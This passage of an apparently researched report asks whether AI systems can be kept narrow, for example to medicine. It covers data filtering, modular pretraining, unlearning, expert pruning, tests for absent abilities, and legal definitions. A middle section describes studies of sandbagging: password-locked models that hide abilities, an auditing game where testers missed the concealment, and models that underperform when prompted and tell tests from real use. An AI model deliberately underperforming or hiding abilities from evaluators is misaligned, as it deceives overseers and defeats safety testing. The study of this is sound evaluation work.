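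The slowdown can also be expressed as a model size. When a developer increases parameters and training data in proportion, the computing power required grows with the square of the number of parameters, so dividing the computing power by 7,000 divides the size by √7,000, or about 84. In medicine, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model is equivalent to an unfiltered one with about 21 million parameters. With document filtering, it is equivalent to one with about 330 million.

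The exact figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. By the same square rule, the smallest of those models used only about 870 times less computing power than the largest. The exam scores are a fairer test, since the filter directly interferes with predicting medical text, and they also indicate that the model learned hardly any medicine. The effect grew with model size, which matters because the leading models are far larger.

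The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much computing power someone would need to put the subject back. To measure how hard it is to restore, Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. Rathi and Radford think a developer could restore a filtered subject fairly efficiently, although an outsider would find it expensive. A filtered general model already has much of the language, biology and statistics that medicine needs, so filtering only partly limits its medical capability.

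The filtered models could also learn to decline medical questions. After refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. A model can apparently recognise that a question is outside its knowledge, which would be useful in a specialist.

### What a filtered model can do with a document in front of it

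In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on larger models and with a more realistic target. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology text that could help someone develop a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. A less strict version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that this rule would have removed from the final stage of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

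The team measured the unwanted knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can easily get right without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the full set right. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

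The team then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied to finished models could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The team retrained the filtered models on only about one token for every 1,800 used in pretraining, so a determined and well-funded group could retrain them on more text.

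But filtering didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included each paper's abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the abstracts, until the team also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt together.

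The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so they tested reading more than expertise in virology. But a much stronger model with a search engine could read thousands of papers and reason about what it found. A medical system trained without computer code might learn some programming from a manual, whereas AlphaZero's chess network can't read one. The more a medical system can learn from what it reads, the less its developer achieves by leaving subjects out of its training data.

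### Models built with removable parts

With data filtering, a developer needs a separate training run for every combination of subjects they want to offer. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to avoid this. Every example can change every weight in ordinary training, but gradient routing makes examples about a chosen subject mainly change a designated part of the network. The developer can then delete that part after training.

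The original method used computing power inefficiently. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several versions of it on models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After full training, the original version performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data did after 20% of that training. A newer version removed biology with less damage to the model's other knowledge.

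Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea further in a method called GRAM. Each layer of their network has a large core that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject. For an input x, the layer's output is

core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology paper passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. General text always updates the core.

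Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Switching modules on and off gave nearly the same results as training five separate models on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and both removed abilities more thoroughly in larger models. They also tried an unlearning method on the same subjects, but retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed its effects.

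GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Each model's score is the share of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same ability, so lower is better on subjects meant for removal. On those subjects, filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. A filter has to let unlabelled virology papers through as general text. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of their content because it has already specialised in virology.

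Developers may also be able to add removable parts to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge into chosen experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The method trains only those experts on hazardous text. It then turns them off while training the other experts on general text, so that any hazardous knowledge the others hold fades through lack of use.

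These methods could give a hospital a model that knows virology but not cybersecurity. The model would still know more than medicine, because its core is always active, and in GRAM the core learns from web pages, scientific papers and ordinary computer code. Roland and colleagues also warn that where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. They measured how well the models predicted text, and don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

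### Biological models trained without certain viruses

Developers have already used data exclusion for safety in models that read genetic sequences. The evidence so far on how well it works is mixed, even though these models are much narrower than language models.

*ViroBench* (2026) tests such models on classifying viruses and predicting which hosts they infect. A DNA model called AIDO.DNA-7B was highly competitive, although its training data contained no viral sequences. It probably learned some viral patterns from the genomes of animals and other organisms, which contain the remains of old viral infections. Classification is a fairly undemanding test, though. BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, also beat some of the models, so a good score doesn't require expertise in virology.

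*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a genome model that its developers had trained without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Brief further training on some of these viruses also improved the model's predictions for a related virus that the researchers had held back. They concluded that data filtering did not protect the model against retraining in this setting.

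The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were much harder to retrain. This may be because related viruses have similar sequences, so a model can learn about many of them from a few, whereas a language model has to learn many facts about biology more or less separately. If so, how well an exclusion withstands retraining depends on how easily someone can work out the missing material from what remains.

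### Why keeping one domain is harder than removing one

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a general model and left nearly everything else. To build a confined medical superintelligence, a developer would have to do the reverse, which would leave far less training data. If a pretraining collection has 10 trillion tokens and 5% of them are medical, removing medicine leaves 9.5 trillion tokens, while keeping only medicine leaves 500 billion. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the full collection suits a model with 500 billion parameters and the medical part suits one with 25 billion. The medical model would have a twentieth of the parameters and a twentieth of the data, so training it would take 1/400 as much computation.

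The developer could make up some of the difference by repeating the medical text or generating more of it, but would still have to add material that teaches ordinary language and general knowledge. Much of that material would also help the model in other fields.

Filtering mistakes also have different effects depending on whether the filter removes one subject or keeps only one. If a filter meant to remove medicine also removes some chemistry or history, a large model can relearn it from the remaining text, so the filter can err on the side of strictness. A filter meant to keep only medicine has to exclude every other subject, including the billing software, court cases and survey methods that appear in medical writing. Even small amounts of text can be enough for a model to learn something about a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some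 basic French from short quotations in English documents.

To check that a model has lost one subject, a developer can also test it in that subject. Checking that it has kept only one subject requires testing it in all the others, which raises the harder problem of proving that an ability is absent.

Removing several dangerous subjects is more practical than keeping a single safe one. In a small experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. The model remained nearly as good at whichever topics they switched on, and switching topics off still worked, though slightly less well. A medical developer could try the same with hacking, weapons and AI research. The resulting model would be limited in those dangerous subjects but not confined to medicine, so it wouldn't be the specialist system that Suleyman described.

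### Experiments that keep only one domain

A few researchers have tried to keep one domain and remove the rest. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a confined medical model. Ordinary unlearning needs a list of what to forget, but Sasaki and colleagues instead used 40,000 texts generated by the model, on the theory that these would sample everything it had learned. They trained the model to make its predictions on such texts as close to random as possible, while also training it on medical instructions. When its predictions were close enough to random, software replaced its answer with a fixed refusal.

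They applied this to four general models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The largest, OLMo-2-7B, also started with the highest medical score.

| OLMo-2-7B, score (%) | Before | After keeping only medicine | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (average of four) | 50.6 | 47.5 | about 27 |
| School mathematics | 71.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.2 | 23.1 | 25 |
| Easy science questions | 76.3 | 47.9 | 25 |
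| Physical common sense | 77.3 | 64.2 | 50 |

The model therefore lost about 3 points in medical skill. Most of this loss came from the medical training, since the same model scored 48.0% when the team trained it on the medical instructions without any forgetting. The three smaller models lost less than a point or gained slightly. These losses are small, but the models were far from expert. The loss could be larger for a system that relies on long reasoning and broad knowledge to solve hard cases.

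The model also kept some abilities outside medicine. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general questions it still handled were about health or biology, which suggests that the model's limits depend on how similar a request is to medicine in the network's internal representations. Most harmful requests were very different from medicine in those representations, so the model blocked nearly all of them, even when users disguised them.

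The team partly reversed the forgetting by fine-tuning a treated model on 400 examples of ordinary instructions, after which about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the earlier training had suppressed these abilities without erasing them, and recommend the method only where nobody will retrain the model. They also trained a network from scratch on the medical data alone, and it scored close to zero. But 52,000 instructions are far too few to teach a network language, so this result is weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve.

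The larger keep-only experiments prune mixture-of-experts models, mainly to save memory. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned general models to keep their programming ability. One was Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which has about 35 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer. Deleting half the experts left its score on one programming test essentially unchanged, at 89.6% compared with 89.0%, but lowered its score on a second from 77.2% to 72.8%. Its perplexity on general conversation (lower is better) rose from 5.2 to 12.0.

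Jha also tried to make a narrow model by keeping the experts that matter much more for code than for general text. With half the experts left, this model scored only 20.1% on the first programming test. The method had deleted experts that matter equally for everything, and these seem to handle basics such as syntax and formatting. This is direct evidence for the argument from prerequisites, because the model needed its general-purpose parts to program.

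When Jha used the better recipe to delete three-quarters of the experts, the first programming score fell to 78.7% and the perplexity on general text rose to 30.9. Less than three hours of retraining on one machine, which changed under 1% of the weights, brought the programming score back to 84.1% and the perplexity down to 9.4. The model regained about half of the programming skill it had lost and, on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the ability to predict general text. Roughly 30% of the retraining prompts were general, which helped, but much of the breadth still came back through the remaining experts.

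Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran similar experiments in biomedicine on four models of 20 to 35 billion parameters. They used 128 biomedical examples to choose which experts to keep. General abilities began to fall as soon as they deleted any experts, but in the models with the most experts, biomedical skill declined little until they had deleted about half.

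They also compared two versions of Qwen3.6 that differed only in how they had chosen the experts.

| Qwen3.6 after pruning | Medical questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Half deleted, chosen with biomedical examples | 0.838 | 0.689 |
| Half deleted, chosen with biomedical and general examples | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Three-quarters deleted, chosen with biomedical examples | 0.665 | 0.387 |
| Three-quarters deleted, chosen with biomedical and general examples | 0.563 | 0.597 |

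With half the experts left, the model had room for both medical and general skills, and giving up the general skills improved its medical score almost not at all. The two competed for space only under much heavier pruning, when the medical score had already fallen a lot. A developer who wants the best medical system therefore has little reason to make it narrow, unless memory is very limited.

Pruning also did some damage that test scores didn't show. After losing half its experts, one of the other models, Nemotron 3 Nano, made unsupported claims in 44.7% of its summaries of research papers, up from 20.1%, although the standard measures of summary quality hardly changed. Another pruned model, which had lost only a quarter of its experts, wrote milligrams where the source had nanograms, a millionfold error that could kill a patient if it happened in a hospital.

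All of these models are much weaker than the systems that diagnose better than doctors. Nobody seems to have published a keep-only version of a leading model, or to have pretrained a large model on only medicine and the language and science it requires. The loss in performance from confining a model with superhuman medical skill is therefore still unmeasured.

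## Tests and definitions: whether narrowness can be verified

A developer that confined a model to medicine would still have to convince hospitals and regulators that it had done so, and a government that wants to exempt narrow AI from a law needs a definition it can apply to real systems. Testers can often easily show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Official definitions don't settle the matter either, and two of the best known classify AlphaFold differently.

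### Why a failed test proves little

Breaking into a test network once shows that a model can hack, but failing a hundred times doesn't prove that it can't, even though inability is the obvious explanation.

Testers may miss an ability because they didn't ask in the right way. Goedel-Prover-V2, the specialised mathematics model, seemed to have lost much of its ability to use software tools until researchers trained it on 100 examples. Testers may also give up too soon. Even before its mathematics training, Qwen3 could solve most of its contest problems if it had enough attempts.

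Missing tools can also hide an ability. A model that can't attack a network from a chat window might succeed with a command line, a search engine and a few days. An outside tester may not have the time or money to provide them, while someone who has stolen the weights can keep trying for months.

The model may also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing for this is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release.

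### What 300 failures show

Suppose that testers give a medical model 300 programming tasks and it fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A developer who says that the model is confined to medicine has to rule out law, chemistry, finance and everything else, not just programming. If testers repeat the exercise in 50 domains and calculate each bound at 95% confidence, two or three of the bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, they can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the domains, which leaves 0.1% for each:

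p = 1 − 0.001^(1/300) ≈ 2.3%

Getting the bound back down to 1% would take 688 tasks in each domain, or 34,400 in total.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, someone who lets it try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting in. The 1% is also an average over tasks, so it could come from a model that always succeeds at one kind of task in every hundred and always fails at the rest.

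The calculation also assumes that the testers drew their tasks at random from the work they care about. They could do this for a fixed list of chess puzzles, but nobody has a list of all the work outside medicine. Failures are also weaker evidence when they share a cause. Some of the fine-tuned models in the transfer experiments scored exactly zero on a test because they didn't answer in the format the marking software expected, and three hundred failures of that kind are little more evidence than one.

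Finally, the bounds apply only to the elicitation methods the testers used. With better prompts, more tools or some fine-tuning, the success rate could be 50%, and the testers could not have predicted this from their statistics.

### Models that hide their abilities

Researchers have hidden abilities in models to find out whether testers can recover them. The usual method is password-locking, which means training a model to do badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Since the researchers have the password, they know what the model can really do.

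The first results were fairly encouraging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. When testers could judge the model's answers but couldn't produce good demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, though less reliably.

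The researchers in that study knew which models were hiding something, but the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not. For this study, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models from Llama 3.3, an openly available general model. Two underperformed on chosen tests by at least 10 percentage points, and the other three were harmless decoys. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the testers.

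The testers first spent 160 hours reading the five models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagging all three decoys. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

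Training worked much better for recovering the abilities than for identifying which models had hidden them. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test restored full performance on that test in every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It sometimes improved the decoy models too, which led to false positives.

Those false accusations matter much less when checking narrowness. A regulator only needs to know whether a medical model can program, not whether it was hiding the skill. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so if its score jumps afterwards, it already had most of the skill. A medical model that behaved like Taylor and colleagues' decoys would therefore fail a test of narrowness, even though its behaviour wouldn't be evidence of concealment.

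However, the demonstration had to come from the test in question. Training on tests where the models already performed at full ability did not reveal abilities hidden on other tests. A regulator would therefore need at least one good demonstration for every domain in which it wanted to rule out capability, and would learn nothing about domains it hadn't thought of. This finding is less encouraging than the 2024 result, probably because the team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the testers.

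The contest had only one team of testers, and its tests had clear right answers. It could make detection look too hard, because the models learned to underperform directly and had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could have noticed. It could also make detection look too easy, because a model with its own reasons for concealment might resist retraining more than a password-locked one does.

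### Underperformance in leading models

Experiments on leading models mostly show that they can underperform when asked, not that they choose to on their own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured each model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, and then told it to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this prompting, and several closed models from leading companies underperformed markedly.

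Other tests give the model a reason to underperform. In one from *Propensities Please* (2026), the model reads that its goal is to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to its modification, and that it should therefore covertly do badly. The researchers count an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong and another AI model, after reading the full transcript, concludes that the mistake was deliberate. This rule avoids counting honest errors as sandbagging, but it depends on the model revealing its intention. A more basic problem, the paper points out, is that testers can only measure underperformance against an ability they may not know about.

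Clinical psychologists have a way around this problem. Someone who exaggerates their memory difficulties may avoid the right answers so consistently that they score worse than chance. On a test of 300 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 75 correct answers, and fewer than about 63 would be suspicious. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports trying this method on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain positions in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across positions, so its score looks like that of an honest guesser.

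These experiments matter less for a system that really is narrow. AlphaZero's chess network can't fake a bad result to avoid modification, because it has no way to represent a test or a regulator. A supposedly medical model that can recognise that someone is testing its programming, and reason about the consequences, is already quite broad.

A developer could hide a model's abilities even if the model wouldn't. If a law exempted narrow systems, a company with a general model would have a financial reason to make it look narrow, for example by password-locking it. A developer could also hide abilities by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow unlearning can leave a model that underperforms in tests but still has the ability. A company could therefore report in good faith that its model had lost an ability that a little retraining would bring back.

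### Stronger tests and the access they need

Testers can learn more if they do more than ask the model questions, but every stronger test requires more access to the model or its history.

| Test | Access needed | How far it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining in other domains | Weights, or permission to fine-tune the model remotely | To the largest models, at a separate cost for each domain |
| Inspecting the training data | All data from every stage, with proof that it is complete | Easily for a protein model; only with automated sorting for a foundation model |
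| Interpretability | Weights and internal activity | To large models for a few known features; to small networks for anything like a full account |
| Formal verification | Weights and an exact statement of what to prove | To small networks and simple properties |

**Retraining.** Fine-tuning on one demonstration can reveal a hidden ability, and longer fine-tuning can measure how strong a capability limit is. The relearning ratio is the useful measure here. It is the amount of training needed to teach the model an ability, divided by the amount needed to train the same ability from scratch. A lower ratio means a weaker limit.

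Showing that a ratio is high is much harder than showing that it is low, which takes only one success with little retraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood retraining on about one token for every 1,800 in their pretraining. If pretraining is the right measure of the training needed from scratch, that shows only that the ratio is above 0.0005. Showing that it is above 0.1 would have taken nearly 200 times as much retraining. Nobody is likely to pay for that much retraining of a leading model in 50 domains, so testers would have to estimate the ratio from smaller models trained in the same way.

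For some systems, the training data is almost enough to determine whether they are narrow. An inspector who saw that AlphaFold's training set contained only protein sequences and structures would have no reason to test its knowledge of unrelated subjects such as tax law.

Inspecting the training data is much less conclusive for a medical language model. Suppose a pretraining collection has 500 billion tokens of computer code and a filter removes 99% of the code. The remaining 5 billion tokens could still teach the model a lot about programming, and they are spread through a collection too large for any person to read. A model can also pick up skills from related material or from documents in its prompt, so clean data doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

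The inspector also has to know that the list of data is complete. If the developer started from someone else's foundation model, the list must go back to the first stage of pretraining, which the developer may not be able to document.

A draft treaty from MIRI shows how much access a government might demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require developers to hand over all training code and data for any fairly large training run before it starts. Inspectors would have to approve the run in person and could ask for saved copies of the model along the way. They could also check declared computations by rerunning them, for example by repeating a short stretch of training from one saved copy to see whether it produces the next. No company currently gives outsiders anything close to this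 much access routinely.

**Interpretability.** Researchers can look for signs of an ability inside the network. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Taylor and colleagues found that probes worked better than reading the models' answers, and correctly pointed to deception in one of the two underperforming models. But the decoys' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the testers had trouble deciding how far to trust the results. Other interpretability methods looked promising after the contest, when the researchers already knew which models were which.

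A probe can find only what researchers have trained it to find. It might reveal that a medical model has a clear internal representation of software flaws, which would be good evidence that the model is not confined to medicine. To show that the model has no abilities outside medicine, researchers would need to explain nearly everything in the network. They can come close to that for small networks trained on artificial puzzles, but not for a model with billions of parameters.

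**Formal verification.** A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. Aguirre hopes for this kind of guarantee. Proofs about neural networks are difficult because there are so many cases. In a common design, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verification software can rule out most of them in groups, and it can prove simple facts about small networks, such as that a slight change to an image won't change its label.

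Apart from the problem of size, a proof needs an exact statement, and "this model can do nothing outside medicine" isn't one, because nobody has a mathematical definition of medicine or of what it means to help with a cyberattack in ordinary English.

Developers can more easily prove things about the software around a model than about the model itself. They could prove, for example, that a diagnostic product only outputs one code from a list of 10,000 diagnoses. Each answer would carry at most about 13 bits of information, which leaves very little room for computer code. That would be a strong deployment limit and useful for a program that reads scans, but a system that has to explain its reasoning to doctors couldn't work within it.

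### The European Union's definition

Regulators have to act before perfect tests exist, so they use rules that are easier to apply. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company brings it to market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for deciding which models are general-purpose. A model should normally count if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose the amount of training computation because developers can estimate it fairly easily,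 but admits that this is an imperfect measure of generality.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common estimate. The previous section's imaginary foundation model, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, would need 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well over the threshold, and also over a higher one of 10²⁵. Above the higher threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The imaginary medical model, with 25 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, would need 7.5 × 10²² operations, just below the lower threshold.

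A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually general, and one above it doesn't if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission gives examples of narrow models that each use 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. One only transcribes speech, and it isn't general-purpose even though it produces text. The others only play chess, predict the weather, simulate physical systems or generate music from lyrics.

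None of these examples resembles a medical system that talks to patients. Such a system takes histories, explains test results and recommends treatments, which a regulator could reasonably call one task or many. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list the tasks that make a model general, and it doesn't specify in its examples how hard a tester has to look for other abilities. A model fine-tuned to refuse everything except medical questions might pass a superficial check. But the Act's definition refers to what a model is capable of, so refusing other questions shouldn't be enough for the model to count as narrow.

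The rules are clearer for a medical product that runs on another company's general model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules for general-purpose models still apply when a company builds the model into another system. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary foundation model, that would be 10²⁵ operations. Medical fine-tuning is likely to need far less, so the provider's duties would stay with the original developer.

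AlphaFold produces the positions of atoms, not language, images or video, so it falls outside the rule of thumb however much computing power it uses. It also resembles the example of a model for physical systems. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why AlphaFold 3 counts as general-purpose elsewhere

Bengio and colleagues similarly define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than specialising in one function or domain. Yet their examples include AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein model, alongside GPT-5 and Claude. They also include Evo 2, the genome model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data.

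Their reason is that people can adapt these models to many tasks. A model trained to predict protein structures can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind to them, and design short ring-shaped proteins. This reasoning makes sense for studying biological risks, since a model useful for many kinds of protein design deserves attention. But all of these tasks belong to molecular biology. The definition is based on how many tasks a model can do, while Suleyman's argument is about domains, and a system can do many tasks within one domain.

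*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the same definition and gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow systems. That seems odd next to AlphaFold 3, because a self-driving car has only one job but must deal with a much more varied world than protein chemistry, including children, roadworks and bad weather. The inconsistency does little harm because neither document has legal force, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned general systems and permitted narrow ones.

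### Draft bans on superintelligence

In MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities".

However, they don't rely on anyone being able to recognise a narrow system. They would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict this before training it, so they use computing power as a substitute. Training runs of up to 10²² operations would need no approval, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval, and larger ones would be illegal. The treaty would presume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. That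 puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when it is so hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

Computing power measures the size of a training run, not its breadth. The limits would allow a small general chatbot and forbid a very large protein model. To correct this, the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, and could even allow runs above 10²⁴. A company might then try to pass off a general model as a medical one. Inspectors would at least have access to the training data, and the company would find it hard to explain a large share of computer code or legal text.

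Two bills from September 2026 take different approaches. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the British one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it. The bill would ban AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't mention breadth. The bill would also restrict four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.

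This is closer to a limit on hazards than a limit on domains, and it has no exemption for narrow systems. The limit would apply to a medical model that could independently design a pathogen, even if the model could do nothing else. The bill would also require developers to manage other abilities that are likely to produce "transferable gains" in the four skills because they share techniques or knowledge. Inspectors could operate and test a system without the company watching, though the inspection power doesn't expressly include retraining it.

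The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, focuses on breadth. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also ban systems capable of disempowering humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent.

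Neither bill is likely to pass, but both are useful as attempts to write the distinction down. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government won't support Sobel's bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that such bills very rarely become law, and that the American one conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

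| Definition | Medical product on a leading general model | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The model inside it is general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Bengio and colleagues | The model inside it is general-purpose | General-purpose, at least in version 3 |
| Scher and colleagues | Could keep using an existing model; a larger new one would need an exception | Allowed, with approval for larger training runs |
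| ControlAI | Depends on the model's power to defeat the authorities and its precursor skills | Almost certainly allowed |
| Sanders and Casar | Banned if the model matches people across a broad range of domains | Almost certainly allowed |

A medical interface makes little difference under any of these definitions, because each classifies a system mainly by its underlying model. MAI-DxO would not count as narrow just because it accepts only questions, test orders and diagnoses. Fine-tuning a general model to refuse non-medical work would also make little difference, at least if regulators tested it properly.

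Only the American wording directly addresses how easily a missing ability could return. The bill's summary doesn't define "easily", but a regulator could define it using the relearning ratio. For example, a model could be treated as having an ability if adding it would cost less than a quarter as much as training it from scratch. In the earlier cost model, a medical system that shared 90% of the training needed for programming could learn to program for a tenth of the usual cost. The law would therefore treat it as able to program, even if it had never written any code.
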